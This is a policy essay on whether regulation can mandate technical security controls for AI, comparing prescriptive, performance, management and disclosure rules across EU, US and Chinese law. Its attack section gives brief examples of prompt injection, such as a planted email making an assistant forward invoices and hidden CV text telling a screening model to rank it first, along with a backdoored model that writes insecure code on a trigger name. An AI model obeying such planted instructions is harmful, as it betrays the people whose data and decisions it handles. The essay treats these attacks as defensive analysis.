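# Whether Regulation Can Mandate Technical Security Controls for AI Systems

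## Security controls, attacks on AI systems and the forms a legal rule can take

Security regulation for artificial intelligence (AI) sets out what companies that build or run AI systems must do to protect those systems against theft, tampering and misuse. Most of the duties now in force name a goal, such as an adequate level of security, or a process, such as a risk assessment, and few name the safeguard engineers must build. Whether a law can usefully go that far is an old question in the regulation of food, chemicals and computer networks, and it now arises for AI, a technology that changes from month to month.

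### What counts as a technical control

The *security controls* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the safeguards for an information system into management, operational and technical controls. All three are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its information. Management and operational controls are organisational measures, such as policies, training courses and a named person in charge. NIST's *technical controls* entry describes safeguards that the system itself executes, primarily through "mechanisms contained in the hardware, software, or firmware components". Encryption is a standard example.

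The word "primarily" matters because people take part in many technical controls. If a company's handbook tells staff never to copy a certain file without a colleague's approval, that is an organisational measure, and it works only as long as staff obey it. If the company instead configures its servers to block the copy command until a second person logs in and approves it, that is a technical control, even though a person still makes the decision. Bypassing it takes an attack or an administrator with the power to switch the check off.

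AI developers already run controls of this type. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) as one of more than 100 security controls in *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025). Others let only approved programs run on staff computers, or restrict the flow of data out of the computing environment where the weights are stored. Anthropic describes the two-party check as a practice borrowed from other security-conscious organisations, and the restriction on outbound data as more specific to protecting weights.

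### How attackers reach an AI system

The simplest attack is to steal the model's weights. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who copies it has the model. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to regulate the most capable general-purpose models, notes the concern that a thief can also bypass the developer's protections and exploit the model at a fraction of the training cost. A thief could, for example, bribe an engineer to copy the file to a portable drive. RAND, a US research institute, catalogued many other routes in a 2024 report and illustrated them with cases from outside AI. In one, intruders entered the retailer Target's network through its heating and ventilation system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. In another, robbers in Chicago overpowered a data centre's guard and stole the servers.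 *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct attack vectors.

The know-how behind a model is harder to protect than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats it separately because it sits in source code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can give some of it away. A rule about copying can cover weights but not most know-how, which isn't a distinct object that someone could copy.

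In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data to make the resulting model misbehave. If a company trains its spam filter on user reports, for example, an attacker could file thousands of false ones that mark a certain kind of fraudulent message as harmless. In model tampering, the attacker changes the finished model. An intruder could replace the model file on a company's server with a version that writes insecure code whenever a particular customer's name appears. Attackers have used the same method on ordinary software. RAND reports that in 2022 a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository of Python code, swapped any cryptocurrency wallet address that a user copied for the attacker's own.

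Other attacks use the model's inputs and outputs. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. For example, an assistant that sorts a person's email might open a message telling it to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger, and forward them. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. A few stickers on a stop sign, meaningless to a driver, may lead a car's vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign. In extraction, the attacker sends queries, often in great numbers, and collects the responses, without having to break into the system. The responses may include a private phone number from the training data, or there may be enough of them to train a cheaper imitation of the model.

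Security engineers understand the theft of model weights far better than they understand poisoning, prompt injection and evasion. Weight theft mostly involves ordinary computers, buildings and employees, which organisations have guarded for decades, while the other attacks exploit the way models learn and respond. *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, said that the new vulnerabilities an AI component may bring into a larger system were largely unexplored. A year later, Schuett and colleagues still saw considerable uncertainty about which AI-specific attacks were feasible and which countermeasures worked. Both judgements are now old enough that they need checking for each control.

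### The system as target and the system as cause of harm

Laws and policy papers often use "security" to cover both attacks on an AI system and harm the system does to others, whether because a user directs it to or because it acts in ways nobody intended. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, call these "effect on model" and "effect on world". They observe that catalogues of attack techniques typically cover only attacks on models, and propose a matching catalogue for attacks that use models. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its report on the measures of May 2025, separating classifiers that block a narrow class of harmful information from protections against the theft of model weights. MITRE proposes different remedies for different cases: assurance requirements for AI components, penalties and better audit trails for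 people who use AI to do harm, and hardened infrastructure against AI that acts autonomously.

The distinction matters in practice because a control for one concern may do nothing for the other. A classifier can block a paying customer's questions about weapons, but preventing someone from copying the weights requires a different control, such as two-person approval. The concerns also overlap. A thief can run stolen weights without the classifier, so a failure to protect the system also endangers third parties. Prompt injection targets an assistant but harms the people whose mail it handles. Containment, meaning isolation, monitoring or shutdown, limits what a system can reach or damage but not who can reach the system.

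### Four forms of rule

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which the regulator intervenes: planning, acting or output. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, applies to the acting stage and names the control the firm must use. A performance-based rule applies to the output stage and sets a result but leaves the means to the firm. A management-based rule applies to the planning stage and requires the firm to assess its risks, write a plan and document what it does, without fixing the controls or the result.

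Meat processing is one of their cases. Rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996 require a processor to identify the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where it can control them, set its own limit for each point, monitor the limits and keep records. The department also tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, which adds a performance standard to these management duties. The tests would not be enough on their own, because they cover a limited number of samples and some meat has to ship before the results are ready.

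A disclosure rule requires a firm to publish what it does. Coglianese and Lazer do not treat disclosure as a separate category of regulation. They treat it as a regulatory goal when its purpose is to inform the public, and government can pursue that goal by prescribing either the means or the result. They count it as an elementary form of management-based regulation when its purpose is to make managers attend to a risk. A separate category is still worth having for AI security, because a firm can comply with a duty to publish its security practices without having any particular practice in place.

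Schuett and colleagues instead use a single scale, from high-level principles to specific rules. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, and a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. They note that some scholars regard "performance-based" and "management-based" as little more than other names for the principle end of the scale. That view obscures the fact that management-based regulation can also be specific. The US Environmental Protection Agency's regulation on chemical accidents lists eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections, and requires refresher training at least every three years. Massachusetts, in its regulations on toxic chemicals, asks firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using less. Both regimes are management-based, but the federal one is far more specific. A security law may therefore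 set out detailed paperwork requirements without naming any control.

### When theory favours each form

Coglianese and Lazer argue that a government that could research, draft and enforce rules at no cost could reach the same result with any form of rule. Because real regulators have limited resources, the choice of form depends on what they can find out at low cost. In their analysis, the two most important factors are how much it costs to measure the result the public cares about and how uniform the regulated firms are, both across the industry and over time.

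A performance-based rule is workable if the result, or a close proxy for it, can be measured cheaply. Such a rule usually costs less than a prescriptive one because each firm can look for the cheapest way to comply. If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, a regulator can identify one good solution and prescribe it. The case for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds, because firms know their own operations better than the government does and the regulator can at least check that they have made a plan and followed it. Management-based rules lose this advantage when the regulator cannot judge the plans or punish bad ones.

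In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this reasoning to AI and argue for management-based rules. A tool that detects skin cancer, a film recommender and a chatbot differ in design, training data and use, and all of them keep changing, so a fixed standard would fit few of them for long. Coglianese and Crum allow exceptions where the problem is well specified. A regulation might require a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis line, and regulators can test an AI-assisted car brake in the same way as any other brake.

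Their argument covers AI products of all kinds, but protecting model weights is a narrower problem. Few companies train the most capable models, the weights are a file on a server, and other organisations established the practice of two-person approval first. By Coglianese and Lazer's criteria, this control is a better candidate for prescription than AI in general. A defence against prompt injection is a worse candidate because it depends on what a given assistant reads and can do.

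Security is hard to measure in either case. The trade publication SecurityWeek notes that thieves could take and misuse weights without anyone knowing. A year without a known theft may mean good security, a lack of capable attackers, or a theft that nobody noticed. A regulator can observe only a proxy, such as whether a hired team of attackers gets in.

Schuett and colleagues place security controls somewhere in the middle of their scale. Controls are complex and depend on details of implementation, which counts against precise general rules, but national security specialists have knowledge, some of it classified, that regulators and standards bodies could draw on. Schuett and colleagues also consider two factors that Coglianese and Lazer's two criteria leave out. The case for a specific rule weakens when the risk is poorly understood, and the case for either a specific rule or close supervision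 grows stronger as firms' interests diverge from the public's.

They generally advise beginning mostly with principles under close oversight and adding rules as practice matures, although they note that US nuclear regulation moved the opposite way from the 1990s. For vulnerability reporting, they propose fairly specific requirements for ordinary software flaws, where norms are established, and looser ones for flaws peculiar to AI. Security controls would suit the same division, since only some of them meet the conditions for specific rules.

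### One control in four legal forms

One security control bars anyone from copying model weights without the approval of a second authenticated person. A legislature could impose this control, or something close to it, on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) in any of the four forms. The wordings below are illustrations.

| Form | Text of the rule |
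|---|---|
| Prescriptive | A frontier developer shall configure every system that stores model weights so that no copying can begin until a second authenticated person has approved it. |
| Performance-based | A frontier developer shall ensure that no person acting alone can copy model weights. |
| Management-based | A frontier developer shall assess the risk of unauthorised copying of model weights, adopt and document a plan to reduce it, carry out the plan and review it every year. |
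| Disclosure | A frontier developer shall publish each year a description of how it controls the copying of model weights. |

The prescriptive text leaves the developer the least discretion, but still a good deal. The developer may appoint an approver who accepts every request within seconds, or one who reports to the person asking. Unless the law defines "model weights", the developer may decide that the term excludes a compressed version of the model. It can also comply in full and remain exposed to every attack that bypasses the copy command, such as malicious code from a supplier, a stolen drive, or two employees acting together. Even an honest approver can be deceived into thinking a copy is legitimate, since RAND stresses that a recruiter for a foreign intelligence service need not reveal the employer and can fit the story to the target's beliefs. The text is also too broad. Read literally,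 it requires human approval every time a commercial service adds capacity, because the service does so by copying weights from storage to more machines.

The performance-based text would let a developer do without the approver. The developer might instead keep the weights in hardware that offers no way to export them, or restrict outbound data so tightly that a lone thief would need months to take them. This freedom is the appeal of a performance-based rule. The word "can" makes the rule hard to apply, because no developer can prove that theft is impossible. A regulator would need a test in which a hired team gets one employee's credentials and some weeks to try to steal the weights. The developer would then comply by stopping that team, which may be much weaker than an intelligence service. The rule also doesn't cover theft by two insiders working together.

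The management-based text allows a developer to conclude that a monthly review of the copying logs is enough. If the developer documents that conclusion and reviews the logs, it complies without two-person approval. If the law required only planning, as the Massachusetts statute on toxic chemicals does, the developer could write two-person approval into its plan and never implement it. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities under that statute reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, but the statute relies on savings that make such projects worthwhile for the firm, and security measures often don't produce such savings.

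In their model of the firm's decision, *M* is the firm's net payoff from carrying out its plan, *C* is the cost of planning, *P*₁ is the expected penalty for not planning, and *P*₂ is the expected penalty for planning without carrying the plan out. A firm that has a plan carries it out when *M* > −*P*₂. A firm that expects to carry out whatever it plans will start planning only when the expected value of *M*, minus *C*, exceeds −*P*₁.

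Suppose that two-person approval costs a developer $3 million a year in delayed work and saves it $1 million in expected losses from theft (both figures are invented). *M* is then −$2 million, regardless of how much a theft would cost everyone else. If an inspector has a one in ten chance of noticing that the control is missing, the fine has to exceed $20 million to make installing the control cheaper than going without it. If planning costs another $200,000, the expected penalty for not planning has to exceed $2.2 million, or the developer saves money by not planning at all. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably a firm that lacks both the incentive to plan and the incentive to carry out the plan.

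Under the disclosure text, a developer could comply by publishing a statement that one administrator copies the weights at will. Fear of embarrassment before customers and investors might prevent that. But unless the law fixed the level of detail, the developer could avoid embarrassment and still comply by referring vaguely to strict access controls. Requiring a precise description of the safeguards would also inform attackers. Ee and colleagues had a similar worry about their proposed catalogues of attack techniques, and urged the catalogues' owners to consider limiting public access.

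### Naming, checking and improving

The question of whether regulation can mandate technical security controls has three parts: whether a law can name a control, whether anyone can check compliance, and whether security improves as a result. For two-person approval, the three answers are not all the same.

A law can name a security control in one sentence, but its drafters must still specify which copies, systems and model versions the control covers, and who keeps the text current. Schuett and colleagues observe that legislation usually takes the longest to update, which is a reason to leave the detail to a regulator or a standards body.

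Inspectors can partly check compliance. They can try to copy the weights with a single login, confirm that the attempt fails and read the approval log. They would have much more difficulty establishing that approvers examine what they approve, or that the developer has listed every place where it stores the weights. Inspectors have a harder job under management-based rules, because they have to judge whether a plan is any good. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 US General Accounting Office report on the meat rules. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant under its jurisdiction, but they typically lacked the technical expertise to evaluate the plans.

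Whether security improves depends on the attackers. Two-person approval obstructs a lone insider and anyone with a single stolen password. It makes the weights safer to the extent that those people would otherwise have succeeded and do not switch to another of the 38 routes. The compliance-security gap is the risk that remains when a developer has met every requirement. Determining its size requires empirical evidence beyond the wording of the rule and a clean inspection.

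## What AI laws say about security

EU law mostly requires AI developers to protect their systems, while US state laws mostly require them to publish an account of how they do so. Neither describes any control in enough detail for an engineer to build it from the statute alone. A Chinese standard sets numerical pass marks, but nearly all of them apply to the content of training data and model answers, and few of the standard's provisions concern attackers.

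### The EU AI Act names attacks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two main security provisions, which bind different companies. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, including software for screening job applicants and scoring credit. Its fifth paragraph requires these systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must address data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. The EU has since pushed back the date from which the article applies.

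Article 15(5) qualifies its list with "where appropriate" and requires only that the solutions be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Suppose a job applicant hides white text in a CV that instructs the screening model to rank it first. Article 15(5) plausibly covers this, because the hidden text is an input designed to cause a mistake. The provider could strip invisible text from every file, train the model to disregard instructions in CVs, or have a recruiter reread the top-ranked ones. The article doesn't specify which of these to use or what share of such attempts may succeed.

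Article 15(5) is written as a performance-based rule, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure resilience. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, and it mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity. A separate article requires a risk management system, which the provider uses to decide what is appropriate. Until someone supplies a test for resilience, Article 15(5) will work much like a management-based rule with a checklist of attacks.

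Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, Article 55(1)(d) has required these providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider that leaves its weights on an open server breaches this duty even if its documentation is good.

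The requirement is weak because "adequate" is vague. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, is more concrete. It mentions model theft, the securing of weights, algorithms and servers, and "cyber and physical access controls". But recitals guide interpretation and impose no duties of their own, so the passage that comes closest to naming a control for these models is not binding. A Code of Practice, and later harmonised standards, are supposed to define "adequate".

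### State laws hold developers to their own descriptions

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. California's Senate Bill 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the Illinois law was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, writes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws share one core regulatory template.

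The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as those with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (ten times the EU figure) and annual revenue above $500 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever it is based. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

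The Illinois Act requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. California's statute has the same clause. New York's has much the same effect, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the state laws with a federal draft.

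This requires a developer to describe how it secures its weights and to follow the practices it describes. The phrase "describes how" would only require disclosure on its own, but the verbs "implement" and "comply with" mean that a developer that publishes a practice and then neglects it breaks the law. The state holds the developer to the security practices it chooses but sets no minimum level of protection. The result is a cross between a disclosure rule and a management-based rule.

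This arrangement gives developers a legal incentive to keep their frameworks vague. Suppose one developer promises "access controls proportionate to risk", and another promises that nobody can copy weights without a second person's approval. The second has in effect written a prescriptive rule for itself, and an engineer who disables the approval step for a weekend puts the company in breach. The first could make the same change and argue that its controls remained proportionate. The second developer could also drop its promise, because the Illinois Act allows material changes to a framework if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

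The Illinois law requires safeguards only indirectly, through whatever safeguards a developer has put in its framework, and the framework duty begins on 1 January 2028. Some commentary makes the duty sound stronger. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, an article for an association of privacy professionals, writes that the law requires developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027, but that is only when the Act as a whole takes effect. The later start for the framework duty matters less than it might, since California already binds the same large companies.

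California's legislature had earlier tried to require security directly. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access to their models. It didn't name a control either, but a court could have found a developer's security unreasonable. Under the state laws that have been enacted, a court would mostly compare a developer's conduct with its own document.

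The weight clause is also narrow. The ten matters in the Illinois Act do not include data poisoning or prompt injection, and the framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. An assistant that forwards a customer's invoices to a stranger falls well below that threshold. The Act also does not define "unreleased", so it is unclear whether the clause covers a model that millions of people use through a website but whose weights have never left the company. In ordinary speech that model has been released, but the better reading is that "unreleased" describes the weights, so the clause still protects them.

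The public may learn little from the published text, because the Act lets a developer redact whatever it must to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. Redaction keeps the details from attackers, but also from customers and investors. The developer has to describe the character of each redaction, justify it and keep the full text for five years. The independent auditor that Illinois requires gets the unredacted version.

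Developers do not always have to report a theft of weights either. The Illinois Act treats unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, as a critical safety incident only when death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and ran it on its own servers without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under that clause. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the same limit applies in the other two states. This is a serious omission for a regulator trying to learn which security practices fail, since the thefts most useful to study are those discovered before anyone is hurt.

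### The federal draft repeats the formula and studies the rest

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (2026) dated 2 June, would carry much of the state model into federal law. It would require large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they carry out ten tasks, including "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The wording improves on the states' in two small ways. "Nonpublic" plainly covers weights that a company keeps to itself while selling access to the model. And a developer that must explain how it "carries out" cybersecurity has less leeway than one that must explain how it "approaches" the subject. The draft still sets no minimum for the practices.

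The draft's definition of an incident departs further from the state laws. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, even if nobody was injured, and the developer would have 15 days to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but for a much smaller class of events. The draft would also have licensed auditors judge whether a developer's framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor applying that test could fault weak protection of weights even if the developer had done everything it promised. But the test is so loose that a security engineer would struggle to derive a requirement from it.

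Obernolte and Trahan name more kinds of attack than the EU does, but attach no duty to them. They list tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, extraction, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training), supply chain attacks and model serialisation attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in a saved model file. A separate clause adds data poisoning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, would write guidelines and voluntary standards on these attacks. Companies could share information with the Center in confidence, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's activity. This rule encourages candour, but it also keeps some of the best evidence about which controls work from anyone who might want to require them.

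The sponsors leave open whether current protections are adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes a section that would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report on the protocols that guard model weights and whether they suffice. Studying the protocols first is sensible if the aim is eventually to mandate security controls.

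The draft would also bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most, and considers the bill's prospects uncertain. For model weights, replacing those laws with the draft's rules would leave the framework duty largely unchanged but would considerably change the reporting of thefts.

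### An executive order, a secret framework and a pledge

On the day that draft appeared, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its policy statement includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but no section requires developers to guard their model weights. The operative sections mainly tell federal agencies to strengthen their own networks, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and direct the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

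Section 3 of the order requires a classified benchmark of frontier models' cyber capabilities, which the Director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which are "covered frontier models". It also requires a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The section's cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements apply to the access that the government receives. These requirements are reasonable, since *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

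The Congressional Research Service also points to a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June, which directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry to secure data centres and advanced AI technologies. That could mean shared intelligence, joint testing or technical help. The memorandum comes closer to protecting model weights than anything in the order does, but companies can decline to take part.

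Officials finished the voluntary framework around its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents or say who had seen them. A report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, describes a meeting on 4 August at which more than ten companies reviewed the text. People who attended said that it covered only closed models and that this round of testing excluded models whose weights anyone can download. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models it covered.

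Conner's full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, with some justification. In June, according to the Yicai report, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of another model to partners whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the outlet that a company could hardly refuse once the White House saw a national security risk. So the government can put pressure on developers without a statute. But this pressure has concerned the release of models with dangerous abilities, and outsiders cannot tell whether the framework requires companies to protect the models themselves. A requirement that only its recipients have read cannot easily guide other developers, auditors or courts.

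The White House also obtained a public pledge at the end of September, when six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". A summary in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds "protections against unintended system access". That phrase could refer to outsiders getting into a model's systems, but it fits a model getting into someone else's systems at least as well.

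On 3 December, the companies and the heads of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four goals under the pledge, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Those standards may name technical controls, but the pledge has no legal force, so only concern for their reputations would hold the companies to them.

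### Defence contracts as a route to binding controls

The federal government can impose security terms on companies that sell to it without regulating anyone else. Congress took this route in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 binds the Department of Defense itself, requiring it to adopt a policy on the security of the AI systems it uses. The section lists much the same attacks as the Obernolte and Trahan draft, from tampering to prompt injection.

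Section 1513 requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The section's definition of the technology to be protected includes model weights, source code and training data. The framework must address insider and supply chain risks, data poisoning, tampering and theft. It must build on existing schemes, including NIST's security publications and the department's certification programme for contractors, and take effect through procurement rules.

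This mechanism could make a named control compulsory in the United States. The certification programme already holds many contractors to detailed requirements, such as multifactor authentication. The statute names no AI-specific control and leaves that choice to the department, which has the advantage that officials can revise a contract clause without a new act of Congress. However, these sections do not bind developers that sell nothing to the department, and a contractor that dislikes the terms can decline the work, though this costs more for companies that earn more from defence.

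### China's numbers are mostly about content

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services, is an example of a numerical rule. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so it is not legally binding in itself. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment of services able to influence public opinion, and the standard sets out how to assess them. In practice, a provider that ignored it would have trouble showing that its service was ready for the public.

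Providers should not use a source of training data if more than 5% of the material from it is unlawful or harmful. Reviewers must then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole data set and find at least 96% of them acceptable. When the check uses keyword lists and classifiers, the sample must be at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of it must pass.

Other requirements apply to the model's answers. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. It needs acceptable answers to 90%, so a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing by having the model refuse everything.

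An annex lists the 31 risks behind these tests. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", nine discrimination, five commercial misconduct, seven the rights of other people, and two the reliability of services for specialised uses. None of the 31 is an attack on the system. Some other provisions in the standard do cover attacks. Under them, the provider should isolate the training environment from the one that serves users, monitor inputs for malicious content, and audit its code and development frameworks for vulnerabilities. Isolating the training environment is a technical control in the strict sense, and it is more specific than any in the Western laws. But these provisions are a small part of the text and have no pass marks.

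A content threshold can't replace a security test. Suppose an attacker plants 250 poisoned documents in a training set of 10 million (both figures are invented). Reviewers checking a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 90% chance of seeing none of them. If they found one and rejected it, the sample would still score 99.975%, above the 96% pass mark. The automated check of a tenth of the data would cover about 25 of the planted documents, but it searches for prohibited content, which a poisoned document doesn't have to contain.

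China could set numerical requirements because it chose a result that is easy to count. Reviewers can read a thousand answers in a few days and agree on how to judge most of them. A comparable figure for prompt injection would require agreement on which attacks to test and how much effort to put into them, and attackers could still use methods that weren't tested.

### The laws side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

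| Law or instrument | Status | Whom it binds | Form of rule | Control named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Adopted 2024; start date pushed back | Providers of high-risk systems | Performance-based, without a measure | None; names types of attack |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Applies since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Performance-based, without a measure | None; a recital mentions access controls |
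| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Disclosure and management-based | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Disclosure and management-based | None |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework duty from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers | Disclosure and management-based | None |
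| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 June 2026 | Would bind large frontier developers | Disclosure and management-based, with an auditor's judgement of adequacy | None; voluntary guidelines on named attacks |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies | Voluntary for developers | None for developers |
| Federal model review framework | Complete by August 2026, unpublished | Nobody formally | Voluntary | Not public |
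| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Signed September 2026; first deadline 31 December | Nobody legally; six companies signed | Voluntary | None yet; control standards due in January |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, sections 1512 and 1513 | Law since December 2025 | Department of Defense and, through contracts, its AI suppliers | Delegated to the department | None in the statute; builds on existing control catalogues |
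| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since 1 November 2025; recommended | Nobody formally; the benchmark for mandatory assessments | Performance-based with numbers, plus some prescriptive items | Isolation of training from user-facing systems; input monitoring |

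## How codes and standards turn a legal duty into controls

The EU AI Act requires "appropriate" security for high-risk systems and "adequate" security for the largest general-purpose models, but leaves other documents to define those terms. European standards are meant to define the first, and a Code of Practice defines the second. Both are voluntary. The cybersecurity standard is still a draft and leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the provider. The Code, published in July 2025, is much more specific and lists safeguards down to the strength of encryption, though a company may substitute others that achieve the same objective.

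### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The process begins with a request from the European Commission, which made its first AI request in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and replaced it in June 2025. The *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects for standards, including cybersecurity. The Commission addressed it to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, which may decline it. The standards must include, where applicable, test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" for assessing compliance. The request is less clear about the form the rules should take. Its preamble describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", but its annex calls for specifications that are "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based". The drafters can therefore choose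 whether to name a control.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the two associations, writes the text. Its members come from industry, small firms, universities and non-governmental organisations, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), so companies that will have to comply with the AI Act can help write the standards for it. A complainant in a European Ombudsman case had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for the two associations and the diversity of the committee's experts. The Commission doesn't draft the standards, but it sometimes sees a text early. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft on risk management went to the Commission before the public could comment.

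The next step is a public enquiry. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the enquiry for the committee's standard on quality management. National standards bodies had 12 weeks to vote and comment, and partner organisations could also comment. A formal vote on the revised text normally follows. In October 2025, with the work running late, the associations decided that they could skip this vote if the enquiry result was positive. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version. Skipping the vote saves months, but the standard can be published with a weakness that was pointed out during the enquiry.

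The European Commission then reviews the published standard. According to its *General FAQ*, if the standard accurately reflects the law, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it a presumption of conformity. This means a provider that follows the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

So far the quality management standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole route. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* records that a formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, so the committee did not use the shortcut. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption to 12 July and the citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. Excluding drafting, the standard took almost a year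 to go from enquiry to legal effect.

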